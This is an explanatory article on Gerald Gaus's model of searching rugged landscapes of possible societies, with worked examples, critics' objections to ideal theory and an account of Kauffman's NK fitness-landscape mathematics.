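# Searching rugged landscapes of possible societies for better arrangements

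## What does it mean to search a landscape of possible societies?

Political philosophers sometimes picture possible societies as points on a terrain. Each point is a social world, a complete arrangement of a society's institutions, rules and background conditions. The height of a point represents how good or just that social world is, and the distance between two points represents how different they are. A landscape is a set of social worlds together with their heights and distances. Reform moves a society across the landscape, which raises the question of which direction to take. A society could always step to the nearest higher ground, or it could identify the highest summit and head for it, even if the route goes downhill for a while.

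The American political philosopher Gerald Gaus (1952–2020) did the most to turn this picture into a subject of study. He spent much of his career on how people who disagree deeply about morality can live under shared rules. His book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) builds a formal model of the landscape with tools from evolutionary biology and the study of complex systems. When it appeared, political philosophers had been debating for about a decade whether knowing what a perfect society would look like helps reformers.

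### Rawls and the target

Work that tries to describe the perfectly just society is called ideal theory, a term that comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Carroll (2016) explains in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, Rawls worked out his principles on the assumption that everyone complies with them and that social and economic conditions are good enough to sustain a just society. Non-ideal theory applies when either assumption fails, as in every actual country. Rawls held that ideal theory must come first, because "until the ideal is identified, non-ideal theory lacks an objective, an aim". Carroll calls this the target view and splits it into two tasks, finding the target and then charting a path to it from the present.

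Rawls's target was a society that satisfies his principles of justice. These require, roughly, equal basic rights for all, and allow only those inequalities that work to the advantage of the worst off. He thought two kinds of regime could satisfy them, liberal democratic socialism and what he called a property-owning democracy, in which private wealth is spread widely.

Gaus traces the ambition back to Plato, who accepted that no real city would match his ideal in every detail but still thought the ideal could guide the building of a better one. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns compares the ideal to a mythical Paradise Island. Knowing where the island lies gives travellers a bearing, though it may tell them nothing about the route, and the bearing is useful only if they also know their own position. Gaus gives as an example the claim on the back cover of Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (2001)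 that American society had moved further from Rawls's idea of justice since 1971. Anyone who makes that claim needs both a description of the just society and a way to measure how far a country is from it.

### Sen and Simmons on the mountain

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the target view in a 2006 essay, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, which Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2019). Sen observed that people who argue about injustice mostly argue about particular wrongs, such as hunger, illiteracy, torture or the lack of medical care. They want to know whether one arrangement is more just than another, and they can compare the two without identifying a perfect one. Likewise, nobody needs to know that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world to compare the heights of Kanchenjunga and Mont Blanc.

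The mountain example shows that we can compare options without knowing the ideal. Sen also denied that knowing the ideal would be enough. Someone who considers the Mona Lisa the best picture in the world still has to work out how to rank a Gauguin against a Van Gogh. We also can't rank the remaining societies simply by how far each falls short of perfection, because they fall short in different ways. If one restricts free speech and another lets its poor go hungry, we can't work out how to weigh those failings from a description of a society that does neither, because the weighing is itself a comparative judgment.

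Sen (2008), in a lecture called *The Idea of Justice*, gave a practical example of the argument. More than 40 million people in the United States then had no medical insurance. If the country fixed that and nothing else, most people would say that justice had advanced. But the country would still be far from perfectly just, so a theory that sorts societies only into "just" and "unjust" would put it in the same category before and after.

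A. John Simmons, a political philosopher at the University of Virginia, defended Rawls's ordering in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He accepts the mountain metaphor but disagrees about the task. As Wiens (2017) reconstructs the exchange in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, Simmons holds that non-ideal theory exists to find a way to the highest ground, not just to ground higher than the present spot. The easiest way up from where a society stands may lead to the top of a foothill. A society that took every available improvement could end there, with no upward step left and the highest summit across a valley. To avoid this, Simmons argues, reformers have to know where the highest summit is.

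The two positions therefore require different amounts of information. As Gaus puts it, Sen needs to know which of two available societies, *a* and *b*, is more just. The defender of the target view also needs to know which of them is closer to a third society, *u*, the ideal. If *a* is more just but *b* is closer to *u*, the two approaches can recommend opposite reforms.

In the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016), the journalist Will Wilkinson nicknamed Sen's advice "just go up" and gave an example of the disagreement from party strategy. Revolutionary communists fought the gradual reforms that led to European social democracy. According to Wilkinson, they knew the reforms made workers' lives better but feared that contented workers would stop short of socialism. He tells the story as a warning, since tens of millions of people died and the promised society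 never arrived. Simmons's worry about the foothill has the same form as the communists' fear, though Simmons's argument doesn't depend on revolution or any particular ideal.

### A town with two roads

An invented example helps define the terms. A town has two through roads, High Street and River Road, and its council can close either one to cars. If it closes High Street, the shops do better and drivers use River Road. If it closes River Road, the town gains a riverside park and drivers use High Street. If it closes both, deliveries and ambulances cannot get through. Everything else stays fixed, so there are four possible social worlds, including the one where both roads stay open. The heights below are made-up scores out of 100, and the distance between two worlds is the number of roads on which they differ.

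| Social world | Height | Worlds one change away | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roads open | 50 | High Street closed (60), River Road closed (70) | Slope |
| High Street closed | 60 | Both open (50), both closed (30) | Local peak |
| River Road closed | 70 | Both open (50), both closed (30) | Ideal |
| Both roads closed | 30 | High Street closed (60), River Road closed (70) | Valley |

A local peak is a social world better than all its near neighbours, though not necessarily the best of all. The town with only High Street closed is a local peak, because reopening High Street or closing River Road would each make the town worse. The ideal is the highest peak, the best social world by some standard, and here it is the town with only River Road closed. To get there from the local peak, the council must change the rule on both roads, and if it changes one at a time, the town will be worse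 off in between.

The two reforms interact: each helps alone, but together they do harm, so the value of closing one road depends on whether the council has closed the other. If the gains had added up, closing both roads would have scored 80, and a council could have got there by making one improvement at a time, in any order. On a landscape with a single peak, "just go up" works because every upward path ends at the summit. Carroll follows other writers in naming such a landscape after Mount Fuji, and Wiens notes that Sen is plainly right about it. Simmons's reply works only if the landscape is rugged, meaning that it has many local peaks because similar social worlds can differ greatly in height.

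The nickname "just go up" hides the fact that Sen's argument also allows comparisons between distant societies. In his example, Kanchenjunga and Mont Blanc can be compared although they stand on different continents. Similarly, a council at 60 can see that the town at 70 is better without any theory of the perfect town. The council gets stuck on the foothill only if it looks just one step ahead, or if it looks further but cannot make both changes at once. Whether real reformers can look further with any confidence is a separate question, and much of Gaus's argument depends on it.

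The distance between two social worlds measures how similar their arrangements are, regardless of how good either one is. Wiens gives the example of three economies, one with unregulated markets, one with markets and redistributive taxes, and one under central planning. We can see that the first two are more alike than the first and third without judging any of them. Distance is only a rough guide to how hard it would be to move from one social world to another, though Carroll treats it as a measure of how feasible the move is. For example, a country may fight for decades over one clause of its constitution and rewrite its whole tax code in a year.

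The ideal depends on which social worlds the landscape includes. The highest peak will be higher if the landscape includes societies of saints than if it includes only societies that real people could sustain. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, uses three mountains to argue that Rawls fell between the two. We stand on A, C is the highest mountain, and Rawls mapped B, which is taller than A but much lower than C. Holbo thinks a map of B helps neither the practical reformer on A nor the philosopher who wants to understand perfection. One commenter replied that B is a goal people can work towards because it makes some allowance for human frailty. In what follows, "ideal" means the highest peak among the social worlds a given theorist includes in the landscape.

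On a landscape, every social world has a height, so any two can be compared and, if their number is finite, at least one is highest. Sen would object that rankings of justice may have permanent gaps, because information is missing or because considerations such as liberty and equality cannot be conclusively weighed against each other. We can then be sure in a great many cases that one society is more just than another, even if there is no best society.

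### From genes to institutions

Political philosophy borrowed the idea of a landscape from biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew a map on which each point stood for a combination of genes, and contour lines showed how well organisms with that combination would survive and reproduce. Natural selection tends to push a population uphill, so it can strand a species on a minor peak. Wright wanted to explain how species cross the valleys. He suggested that small, partly separate populations drift downhill by chance, that some of them reach the foot of a higher peak, and that their success then spreads to the rest. Half a century later the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman gave such landscapes an exact mathematical form, the NK model, in which the number of features and the connections among them determine how rugged the landscape is. Gaus applied Kauffman's model to social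 worlds.

Some readers of Gaus's book thought its talk of landscapes was a figure of speech. Replying to a symposium on the book, Gaus (2018) compared its terms to those of game theory. Prussian officers in the nineteenth century trained with a board game of war, and the young John von Neumann, later one of the founders of game theory, played a version of it with his brothers. Game theory kept the words "player" and "move" but gave them strict definitions that no longer depend on any board. Gaus held that "peak" and "height" had also gained strict definitions, and that replacing them with formal notation would change nothing.

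Wiens accepts much of this but still sees a danger. Every landscape depends on a standard that assigns the heights, and philosophers who argue about how to move around on it may forget to ask what justifies that standard. The formal version has the same problem. Much political disagreement is about the scores themselves, which were stipulated in the town example.

### If the choice could become permanent

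So far, societies have rarely been stuck on a lesser peak for good, because rulers die, generations replace one another, regimes fall and neighbouring countries set examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, might change that. Laws and regimes have always depended on officials, soldiers and voters who grow old, change their minds or refuse to cooperate. If AGI systems administered and enforced an arrangement, it might depend on these people far less and could end in lock-in, where some feature of civilization becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time.

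Suppose the town council could vote on its roads only once. If it closed High Street, the town would lose the better arrangement for good, whereas an ordinary council could reconsider after a few years. This favours Simmons, because it is a reason to look hard for the highest summit before settling anywhere. But if the council used its only vote on a grand plan and closed both roads, the town would be stuck at 30, below where it started. Permanence makes both mistakes worse, and which one a society has more reason to fear depends on how rugged the landscape is and how far anyone can see across it.

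## How does Gaus model the search for a just society?

To say how rugged a landscape is, we need to know the height of each social world and the distance between any two. In the town example both were given, but nobody has a table of heights for whole societies. In *The Elusive Ideal*, the chapter of his book that sets out the model, Gaus (2016) derives heights and distances from what he calls a perspective, a complete way of describing, comparing and scoring social worlds. The chapter covers a search under a single perspective, so everyone who takes part judges societies in the same way.

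### The parts of a perspective

Gaus counts five parts in his model, while Wiens counts seven because he splits Gaus's "mapping function", which leads from the features of a society to its score, into three steps. The longer list is easier to follow, and the town with two roads can illustrate each item.

| Wiens's seven parts | Gaus's five | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for judging social worlds | Evaluative standards | Shop trade, green space, vehicle access |
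| Weights that combine the standards | Mapping function | 30%, 30% and 40% |
| Features that matter to the standards | World features | Whether each road is open to cars |
| Models of how the features interact | Mapping function | Forecasts of sales and traffic |
| A score for each social world | Mapping function | 50, 60, 70 or 30 |
| An ordering by similarity | Similarity ordering | Closing one road changes the town less than closing both |
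| A distance between any two worlds | Distance metric | The number of roads on which they differ |

The standards are the qualities that make a society better or worse, such as liberty, equality or welfare. Someone who holds several must decide how much each one counts. The features are the facts about a society that bear on those standards. Gaus gives the example of a "bleeding-heart libertarian", who wants limited government but also cares about the poor. They would notice whether a society allows budget deficits, tax increases and cuts to vital services. Someone with different standards would describe the same country using different features.

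We can't tell from a list of a society's features what life there would be like. For that we need a model, a theory of what a given combination of features would produce. Wiens imagines a society with equal incomes in which the state forces people into the jobs it assigns them. To judge it, we have to estimate how much force the state would need, whether people would take their jobs willingly and how well off they would be. Gaus calls this the modeling task. We can draw on experience to model societies much like our own, but we have to rely mostly on theory for unfamiliar ones. Much of Gaus's case against ideals rests on his view that this theory is unreliable.

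The score comes from applying the weighted standards to the predicted results. The town's heights could have come from the following forecasts, which are also invented.

| Social world | Trade | Green space | Access | Score at 30/30/40 | Score at 50/10/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roads open | 40 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| High Street closed | 80 | 20 | 75 | 60 | 72 |
| River Road closed | 40 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 58 |
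| Both roads closed | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

With the original weights, the ideal is the town with River Road closed. If the council moves 20 points of weight from green space to trade, the ideal becomes the town with High Street closed, although the forecasts have not changed. Two councillors who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about which summit is the highest.

Gaus measures the distance between social worlds without using their scores. He starts by comparing three worlds at a time, judging whether *x* is more like *y* or more like *z*. If it is more like *y*, he writes (*x* ∼ *y*) > (*x* ∼ *z*). Enough of these judgments will put all the social worlds in order of similarity, and the last step turns that order into numbers. Gaus rejects feasibility, the difficulty of getting from one society to another, as a measure of distance because he thinks it cannot supply a coherent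 ordering. One problem is that a distance has to be the same in both directions, whereas governments often find it easier to grant a benefit than to take it away.

### Two conditions for a useful ideal

Gaus sets two conditions that a theory of the ideal must meet if reformers are to need it as a guide. The Social Realizations Condition requires the theory to let us rank social worlds by how just they would be in operation. The Orientation Condition requires the theory's overall assessment of a social world to take into account how close that world is to the ideal, measured by similarity of features rather than of justice scores. Wiens places everything that leads to the score under the Social Realizations Condition, and says the Orientation Condition draws on the features, the similarity ordering and the distance measure.

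Sen's comparative approach meets the Social Realizations Condition and does without the Orientation Condition. If a theory of the ideal did the same, it would give reformers Sen's advice, which is to pick the better of the available societies, and its description of perfection would be unnecessary. Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, summarizes Gaus's reasoning in *Ideal Theory* (2020). He says a theory that identifies no ideal society isn't an ideal theory, and one that never uses its ideal to orient political action is useless. Stone adds that having all the parts of a perspective doesn't guarantee that a theory will identify an ideal or use it for orientation, since someone could have standards, scores and distances without picking out an ideal.

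### Ten domains, 59,049 societies

Scott Page, a social scientist who studies complex systems, devised a small example that distinguishes a society's score from its distance to other societies, and Gaus used it in his 2018 replies to critics. A society has ten domains in which it must allocate resources or opportunities, and in each it chooses a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D). To pick a firm to build roads, for instance, it could hold an auction, have officials apply fixed criteria or let elected representatives vote. Three options in each of ten domains make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible social worlds.

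Suppose the ideal is MMMBBBDDDD, with a score of 100. Another world's distance from the ideal is the number of domains in which the two differ.

| Social world | Score | Domains that differ from the ideal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: MMMBBBDDDD | 100 | None | 0 |
| *x*: MMMBBBDDMB | 80 | Ninth and tenth | 2 |
| *y*: MMDMMMBBBB | 90 | Third to tenth | 8 |

Society *x* has nearly all the institutions of the ideal, and *y* has only two of them, yet *y* is more just. A reformer who follows Sen chooses *y* and gains 10 points. A reformer aiming for the ideal may prefer *x*, because it is two changes away and *y* is eight away. But the route from *x* passes through either MMMBBBDDDB or MMMBBBDDMD, either of which could score well below 80.

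Few social worlds are as near to the ideal as *x*. Only 20 differ from the ideal in a single domain and 180 in exactly two, while on average a world differs from it in between six and seven. So unless a society has already been heading towards an ideal, it will probably be far from it.

Counting domains treats every change as equally large, but Gaus's own version of the example does not. He uses only four domains: public goods, private goods, the distribution of incomes and the distribution of jobs. The present society is BMMM, with a score of 50. A market socialist's ideal is DMDD, where citizens vote on everything except private goods, with a score of 100. If the society puts only public goods to a vote, it becomes DMMM, which is nearer to the ideal. Gaus supposes that justice then falls to 40, because the rich can use their money to control the vote. If officials instead take over only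 the distribution of incomes, the society becomes BMBM, and justice rises to 60.

Gaus places BMBM further from the ideal than the present society, although each differs from the ideal in three domains. He considers BMBM a step away because an expert elite would gain power over the economy, and the socialist's ideal is self-government. He admits that another perspective could put BMBM on the road to the ideal, and he calls the descriptions behind his distances "normatively loaded". The distance measure therefore includes judgments about what matters, but it remains separate from the score, since Gaus ranks BMBM as both better than the present society and further from the ideal. He calls this conflict between a nearby gain and progress towards a distant ideal "the Choice".

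### Three shapes of landscape

The score of social world *x* is *j*(*x*). World *x* is closer in score to *y* than to *z* if |*j*(*x*) − *j*(*y*)| is less than |*j*(*x*) − *j*(*z*)|. On a smooth landscape, worlds with similar features also have similar scores. A landscape is more rugged when this link is weaker.

Seven imaginary social worlds, A to G, form a row, each a single reform away from the next. The society starts at C, and F is the ideal.

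| Landscape | A | B | C (start) | D | E | F (ideal) | G | Average gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 35 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Moderately rugged | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Maximally rugged | 70 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 90 | 20 | 50 |

On the landscape with one peak, a society that follows the rule "just go up" moves from C to D, E and F. Gaus agrees with Sen that an ideal adds nothing in this case.

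On the maximally rugged landscape, societies more similar to the ideal are no more just, even on average. E is one reform away from the ideal, F, but is the worst society in the row. An ideal could help only people who knew the scores exactly and could be sure of reaching F itself, because a near miss would leave them with a score of 5 or 20. As Wiens explains, rough comparisons are no use here because a small reform may bring a great improvement or a disaster.

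Simmons could be right on the moderately rugged landscape. A society at C that moves to its better neighbour, B, gets stuck at 60, while the way to F leads down through D. Knowing about F therefore changes which way the society should move. Similarity still matters too, because F's neighbours, E and G, score 55 and 60, so a society that aimed at F and narrowly missed would be better off than at C. Gaus concludes that an ideal can be a necessary guide only on landscapes of this kind.

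Moderate ruggedness is necessary for that but not enough. The society must also be able to tell where F is and how just it is, and Gaus doubts that anyone can judge such unfamiliar arrangements. The row of seven is also much simpler than a real landscape. In the ten-domain example, each social world has 20 neighbours, so a local peak has to be better than all 20, not just two.

In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, the philosophers Blain Neufeld and Lori Watson, who defend Rawls, think that Gaus gives up too much even on the landscape with one peak. They ask us to imagine two smooth mountains. One leads to the society that classical utilitarians want, which has the greatest total welfare, and the other to Rawls's just society. A country might climb both for a while, but sooner or later a step up one would be a step down the other. A description of each summit would help citizens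 decide which to climb. They are right that ideals can help people choose between the two perspectives, but each perspective has its own set of scores, and Gaus's three cases apply only after someone has settled on one.

### Where do the scores come from?

Wiens's main objection also concerns the choice of a standard. He distinguishes the logic of navigation, which concerns the information we need to reach the highest peak, from the logic of justification, which concerns why that peak counts as highest. Gaus's model covers navigation. It takes each social world's score as given and treats the world with the highest score as the ideal. The reasoning behind the scores stays in what Wiens calls a black box.

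Wiens illustrates Gaus's scores with the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, education and income into a single number. Statisticians can calculate Angola's number without looking at Norway's, and Norway ranks first because its number is the highest, not because it came out ahead in direct comparisons with every other country. Gaus chose scores because direct comparisons might run in a circle, with *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z* and *z* better than *x*, and then no society would be best. Wiens replies that Gaus could have assumed that the comparisons never run in a circle, which is a much weaker assumption than that justice comes in measurable amounts.

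Part of the model would still work after that change. To find the peaks in the row of seven, we need to know only which of any two neighbours is better. But a reformer needs numbers to weigh a loss now against a gain later, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether a chance of reaching 90 is worth a fall from 50 to 40.

Wiens also offers his own account of how philosophers justify ideals. They begin with a set of possible societies and some principles for comparing them, then limit the set by making assumptions about how people and institutions work. Their theory of justice describes the best societies that remain. On his reading, Rawls was looking for terms of cooperation that free and equal people committed to fairness could accept. Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state that does little more than protect people's rights, was trying to solve the problem that without a government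 those rights are enforced unreliably and with bias. In each case the ideal is the best of a restricted set, and different assumptions might produce a different ideal. Wiens thinks Gaus argues the same way for his Open Society, an order in which people with different ideals share basic rules.

Gaus replied in 2018 that Wiens's account has only one measure, while his own has two. Wiens only ranks the possible societies, so in his account none of them is nearer to ours than any other. Economists have long used models with a separate measure of position. In 1929 Harold Hotelling studied where shopkeepers locate along a street, and Anthony Downs later applied the idea to politics by replacing the street with a range of ideological positions. Gaus adds the case of a manufacturer who wants a better product. She cannot rank all the possible designs because she has no blueprints for most of them.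 She can assign most of her research teams to small changes, but then she may end up perfecting a design that no small change can improve. Gaus cites the Sony teams that worked on making the best Betamax video recorder.

This reply succeeds as an account of navigation. The choice between making local improvements and heading for the ideal makes sense only if some societies are nearer than others, and Wiens's version has no way to represent that choice. But Wiens had already accepted that the model is useful for navigation. He objected to the scores, which a measure of distance does not explain.

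Gaus says that he deliberately left open how the scores are justified. He wanted a model that would fit any ideal, whether it rests on liberty and reciprocity or on sanctity and respect for authority. Building in an account of good justification would have favoured some perspectives from the start. He calls this normalizing, and he thinks most political philosophers do it, either by arguing for one correct perspective or, like social contract theorists, by accepting a group of similar ones. This is a good defence of the model's generality, but it means that every result depends on the scores someone puts in. The town council can't use the model to decide whether green space deserves 30 per cent of the weight or 10, although that choice determines which road to close.

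Gaus also argues against the idea that an ideal is just the best of a set. He thinks it makes ideals too easy to find, because almost any set of options has a best member, even if all of them are bad. He also thinks it makes them too hard to find, because we would have to compare a society with every other to be sure that it is the best. Plato in the *Republic*, Thomas More in *Utopia* and Francis Bacon in *New Atlantis* described a society in which people treat one another with full justice and took that as the ideal, without making this comparison. On the second point, though, Gaus's model leaves him in much the same position as Wiens. If the ideal is the social world with the highest score, we have to score all the others before we can be sure of it. He can avoid this only if the scale has a fixed maximum, so that a society can be fully just whatever other societies are possible.

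Gaus's claim that the model no longer needs the mountain metaphor is right about the model's definitions. He thinks models often begin as metaphors. Early electricians thought of electricity as a liquid, so they tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Later scientists could drop the comparison. Similarly, anyone can find the peaks in the row of seven without thinking about mountains. But precise definitions cannot show that real societies have definite scores for the model to work with.

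In *The Best and the Rest*, a draft book on idealistic thinking in politics, Wiens (2024) goes further than Gaus in one respect. He argues that models of ideal societies give us no reason to prefer one policy or principle to another, though they help us work out what words such as "freedom" and "equality" mean. If he is right, reformers cannot use an ideal to decide which way to go, even on a moderately rugged landscape that they can see perfectly well.

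### Does anyone hold a theory like this?

Stone's more basic objection is that Gaus never shows why a theory of the ideal ought to work in this way, and that Gaus's model matches no contemporary theory of justice. Stone thinks it does not fit even a libertarian theory such as Nozick's, which might seem the closest match because libertarians attach great importance to their ideal state. In his view, libertarians judge a society only by its distance from that ideal, and so have no separate measure of justice.

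On a landscape, such a theory would make a society's height depend only on its distance from the ideal. Every step towards the minimal state would be a step up, there would be a single peak, and the Choice would never arise. We would still need the ideal to tell which steps led up. Gaus's treatment of the one-peak case overlooks this because he assumes that we can score societies before we have identified the best one. Barrett's (2026) survey, *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, asks separately whether an ideal provides a benchmark for comparing how just societies are and whether it provides a target for long-term reform. Gaus's model tests ideals only as targets.

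Gaus's 2018 replies, published before Stone's article, contain part of an answer to it. In them, Gaus says he is modelling "an interesting class of ideal theories" and never claimed to cover all of them. That doesn't fully meet the objection, since his clearest examples are Plato, More and Bacon, and Stone is asking about the theories that philosophers defend today. The target view provides a better answer. Anyone who agrees with Simmons that a society should sometimes accept a loss to get nearer to perfect justice needs a way to measure both the loss and the nearness, even if no one has written these measures down. Stone is right that Rawls never published a distance measure, but the claim on the back cover of *Justice as Fairness* presupposes one.

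### The defence of Rawls

Neufeld and Watson defend both Rawls's ideal and his way of using it. In *A Theory of Justice*, everyone in a well-ordered society accepts the same principles of justice. Rawls later concluded that free citizens would keep disagreeing, even about justice, and that several conceptions of justice are reasonable. Gaus took this to mean that the theory had ended "in disarray". Neufeld and Watson think it needs only a revised ideal. In their version, each citizen supports some reasonable conception of justice, and the main institutions satisfy at least one of these conceptions. Citizens know all this, and they settle basic political questions by giving reasons that others can accept. A conception is reasonable only if it guarantees certain basic rights, gives them special priority and ensures that everyone has the means to use them.

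On the landscape, this ideal would be more like a plateau than a summit, since many different societies could qualify. That makes it easier to reach but less exact as a guide, because two reasonable conceptions may favour different reforms. Neufeld and Watson leave citizens to settle such differences through democratic politics. They conclude that their ideal is close to Gaus's Open Society. If so, they have saved Rawls's ideal by giving up the single destination that Gaus attacked.

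Neufeld and Watson also deny that Rawls's followers face the Choice. They list possible reforms for the United States, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care, guaranteed employment, fairer education and limits on inheritance. They argue that each would make the country more just by Rawls's standards and also bring it closer to a property-owning democracy. They find very few examples in Gaus of people giving up nearby improvements for an ideal, and those come mainly from twentieth-century communist movements. Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, similarly complains that the ideals Gaus often seems to have in mind are "infamous ideologies" of little relevance to the daily decisions of a democracy.

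Neufeld and Watson require that the reforms be "mutually realizable", so that none undermines another. Gaus replies that this is not enough, because institutions that can exist together may still work together badly. In his example, a society votes on public goods but lets the market set incomes, and the rich end up controlling the vote. He also cites Elinor and Vincent Ostrom's fieldwork on how communities govern themselves, which found that changing a single rule can lead to very different outcomes, because each rule depends on the others.

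Gaus is right that the benefits of compatible reforms need not add up. But that doesn't show that the reforms on this list would clash, and public funding of campaigns targets the weakness that lowers the score in his example. He made up the scores of 50, 40 and 60, and Neufeld and Watson offer no measurements either. Gaus claims only that the Choice is almost certain to arise if a just society has many institutions that affect one another's results strongly enough, and he allows that critics may question whether this applies to a given case. The dispute over Rawls therefore depends on how strongly real institutions interact.

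## What makes a landscape rugged, and how hard is it to search?

Local peaks come from interactions between a society's features, as in the town with two roads. Kauffman's NK model makes this connection exact, and Gaus bases his claim about the Choice on that model.

### The NK model

A world in the model is a list of *N* features, each in state 0 or state 1, so there are 2ᴺ possible worlds. Every feature contributes something to the height of the world. The size of the contribution depends on the feature's own state and on the states of *K* other features, where *K* can be anything from 0 to *N* − 1. The height is the average of the contributions:

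*j*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ(state of feature *i*; states of its *K* partners), summed over *i* = 1 to *N*

In biology the features are genes or traits, and Kauffman and Johnsen use *K* for the number of other genes or traits that affect each one's contribution to fitness. Each feature needs a table of 2ᴷ⁺¹ numbers, one for every combination of its own state and its partners' states. Kauffman filled the tables with random numbers between 0 and 1. When any feature behind a contribution changes, the new number is therefore unrelated to the old one, an effect that Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, compares to pulling a card out of a house of cards.

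An invented fishing village illustrates the formula. The village can adopt or reject each of three rules: a limit on each boat's catch, the weighing of every catch at the harbour, and fines. Here *N* = 3 and *K* = 1. The limit's contribution depends on whether catches are weighed, the contribution of weighing depends on whether there are fines, and the contribution of fines depends on whether there is a limit to enforce.

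| Rule (and its partner) | Neither in force | Only the partner | Only the rule itself | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (weighing) | 60 | 80 | 40 | 81 |
| Weighing (fines) | 60 | 60 | 25 | 94 |
| Fines (limit) | 60 | 50 | 0 | 95 |

If the village adopts only the limit, the three contributions are 40, 60 and 50, and the height is 50. The other heights are calculated the same way. The digits stand for the limit, weighing and fines, in that order.

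| World | Rules in force | Height | Heights one change away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | 60 | 50, 55, 40 |
| 100 | Limit | 50 | 60, 52, 65 |
| 010 | Weighing | 55 | 52, 60, 58 |
| 001 | Fines | 40 | 65, 58, 60 |
| 110 | Limit, weighing | 52 | 55, 50, 90 |
| 101 | Limit, fines | 65 | 40, 90, 50 |
| 011 | Weighing, fines | 58 | 90, 40, 55 |
| 111 | All three | 90 | 58, 65, 52 |

The landscape has two peaks, 000 and 111. A village with no rules gets worse whichever rule it adopts first, although it would be best off with all three. It can adopt them in six orders, and in five of them it falls to 52 or lower. The smallest drop comes from adopting weighing, then fines, then the limit, which takes the village from 60 to 55, then 58, then 90. Even in this order the village could easily turn back, because after the first step its biggest single improvement is to stop weighing and return to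 60.

The effect of each rule depends on which other rules the village already has. Fines lower the village's score by 20 points if it has no other rules, but raise it by 3 if it already has weighing, by 15 if it has the limit and by 38 if it has both. Page points out that such interactions also make large improvements possible. If each rule always had the effect it has alone, the village could never score above 60.

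### From one peak to thousands

If *K* = 0, every feature has a better state whatever states the others are in. This gives Gaus's landscape with one peak, where every improvement brings a climber one step closer to the peak. A climber who starts at random needs *N*/2 steps on average to reach it.

If *K* = *N* − 1, each contribution depends on every feature, so a single change replaces all the contributions and each world has a random height independent of its neighbours'. This is Gaus's maximally rugged landscape. A world and its *N* neighbours are each equally likely to be the highest of the group, so the chance that a given world is a local peak is 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1). With 20 features, there are about 50,000 peaks among a million worlds. A climber gets stuck after roughly ln(*N* − 1) steps, which is about three for 20 features.

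Between the extremes, *K* determines how well one world's height predicts a neighbour's. Changing one feature replaces its own contribution and, on average, those of *K* others that depend on it, leaving *N* − *K* − 1 unchanged. The correlation between the heights of neighbouring worlds is the share of contributions that stays unchanged, 1 − (*K* + 1)/*N*.

| *N* = 12 (4,096 worlds) | Correlation between neighbours | Local peaks |
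|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| *K* = 4 | 0.58 | 46.5 on average in 30 landscapes |
| *K* = 11 | 0 | 315 expected |

Reia, Gomes and Fontanari generated the 30 landscapes behind the middle figure to test how groups solve problems (*Policies for allocation of information in task-oriented groups*, 2019). The landscapes had from 31 to 56 peaks each, so *N* and *K* alone do not determine how many peaks a particular landscape has.

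The peaks also spread out as *K* grows. Altenberg reports that when *K* is small, the highest peaks share many features, so finding one good peak helps a climber locate the others. This help gradually disappears as the number of interactions rises.

### Typical peaks sink, but the summit doesn't

When *N* and *K* grow together, climbers end up on lower and lower peaks. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe. For large *K*, the average height of a local peak is approximately

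μ + σ√(2 ln(*K* + 1)/(*K* + 1)),

where μ is the mean of the random contributions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If contributions range evenly from 0 to 100, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation about 29. The formula then puts typical peaks at about 69 for *K* = 10, 59 for *K* = 100 and 53 for *K* = 1,000.

The cause is averaging. The average of two dice rolls is often five or more, but the average of a thousand almost never is. Likewise, a height that averages many unrelated contributions is nearly always close to the mean. A local peak only has to be higher than its neighbours, and a group of worlds that small is unlikely to include one far above the mean. Adding features without adding interactions does not have this effect, because the formula depends only on *K*.

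By contrast, the highest peak stays about 1.18 standard deviations above the mean on very large landscapes where contributions are normally distributed and *K* is a fixed proportion of *N*, whatever that proportion is. Chen and Tang (2025) proved this in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*. By the formula above, a typical peak at *K* = 100 is only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. So "just go up" leads to a society barely better than one picked at random, even though the best one is as good as ever.

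Chen and Tang also proved that the number of worlds almost as good as the best grows exponentially with *N*. These include a similarly large collection in which any two worlds differ on about half their features. Any path between two of these worlds that stays close to the maximum must change about half the features in at least one step. Paths with smaller steps exist through worse worlds if *K* is a small enough fraction of *N*.

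These results support Simmons in the argument about ideals, because the loss from settling on a foothill grows with complexity. But they also help the other side, because they suggest that a society could be nearly as good as the ideal while having little in common with it. A description of the ideal would then be a poor guide to most other excellent societies.

Biologists have found a similar pattern in at least one real landscape. Chen and Tang cite a large evolutionary experiment that identified 514 local peaks, only 74 of them high. No one has made a comparable map of societies.

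### How hard is it to compute the best world?

A planner who knew every contribution could calculate the best world without following the slopes. If there are few features, a computer can score every world. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ worlds, too many to score, so the planner needs a shortcut. Whether one exists depends on which features interact.

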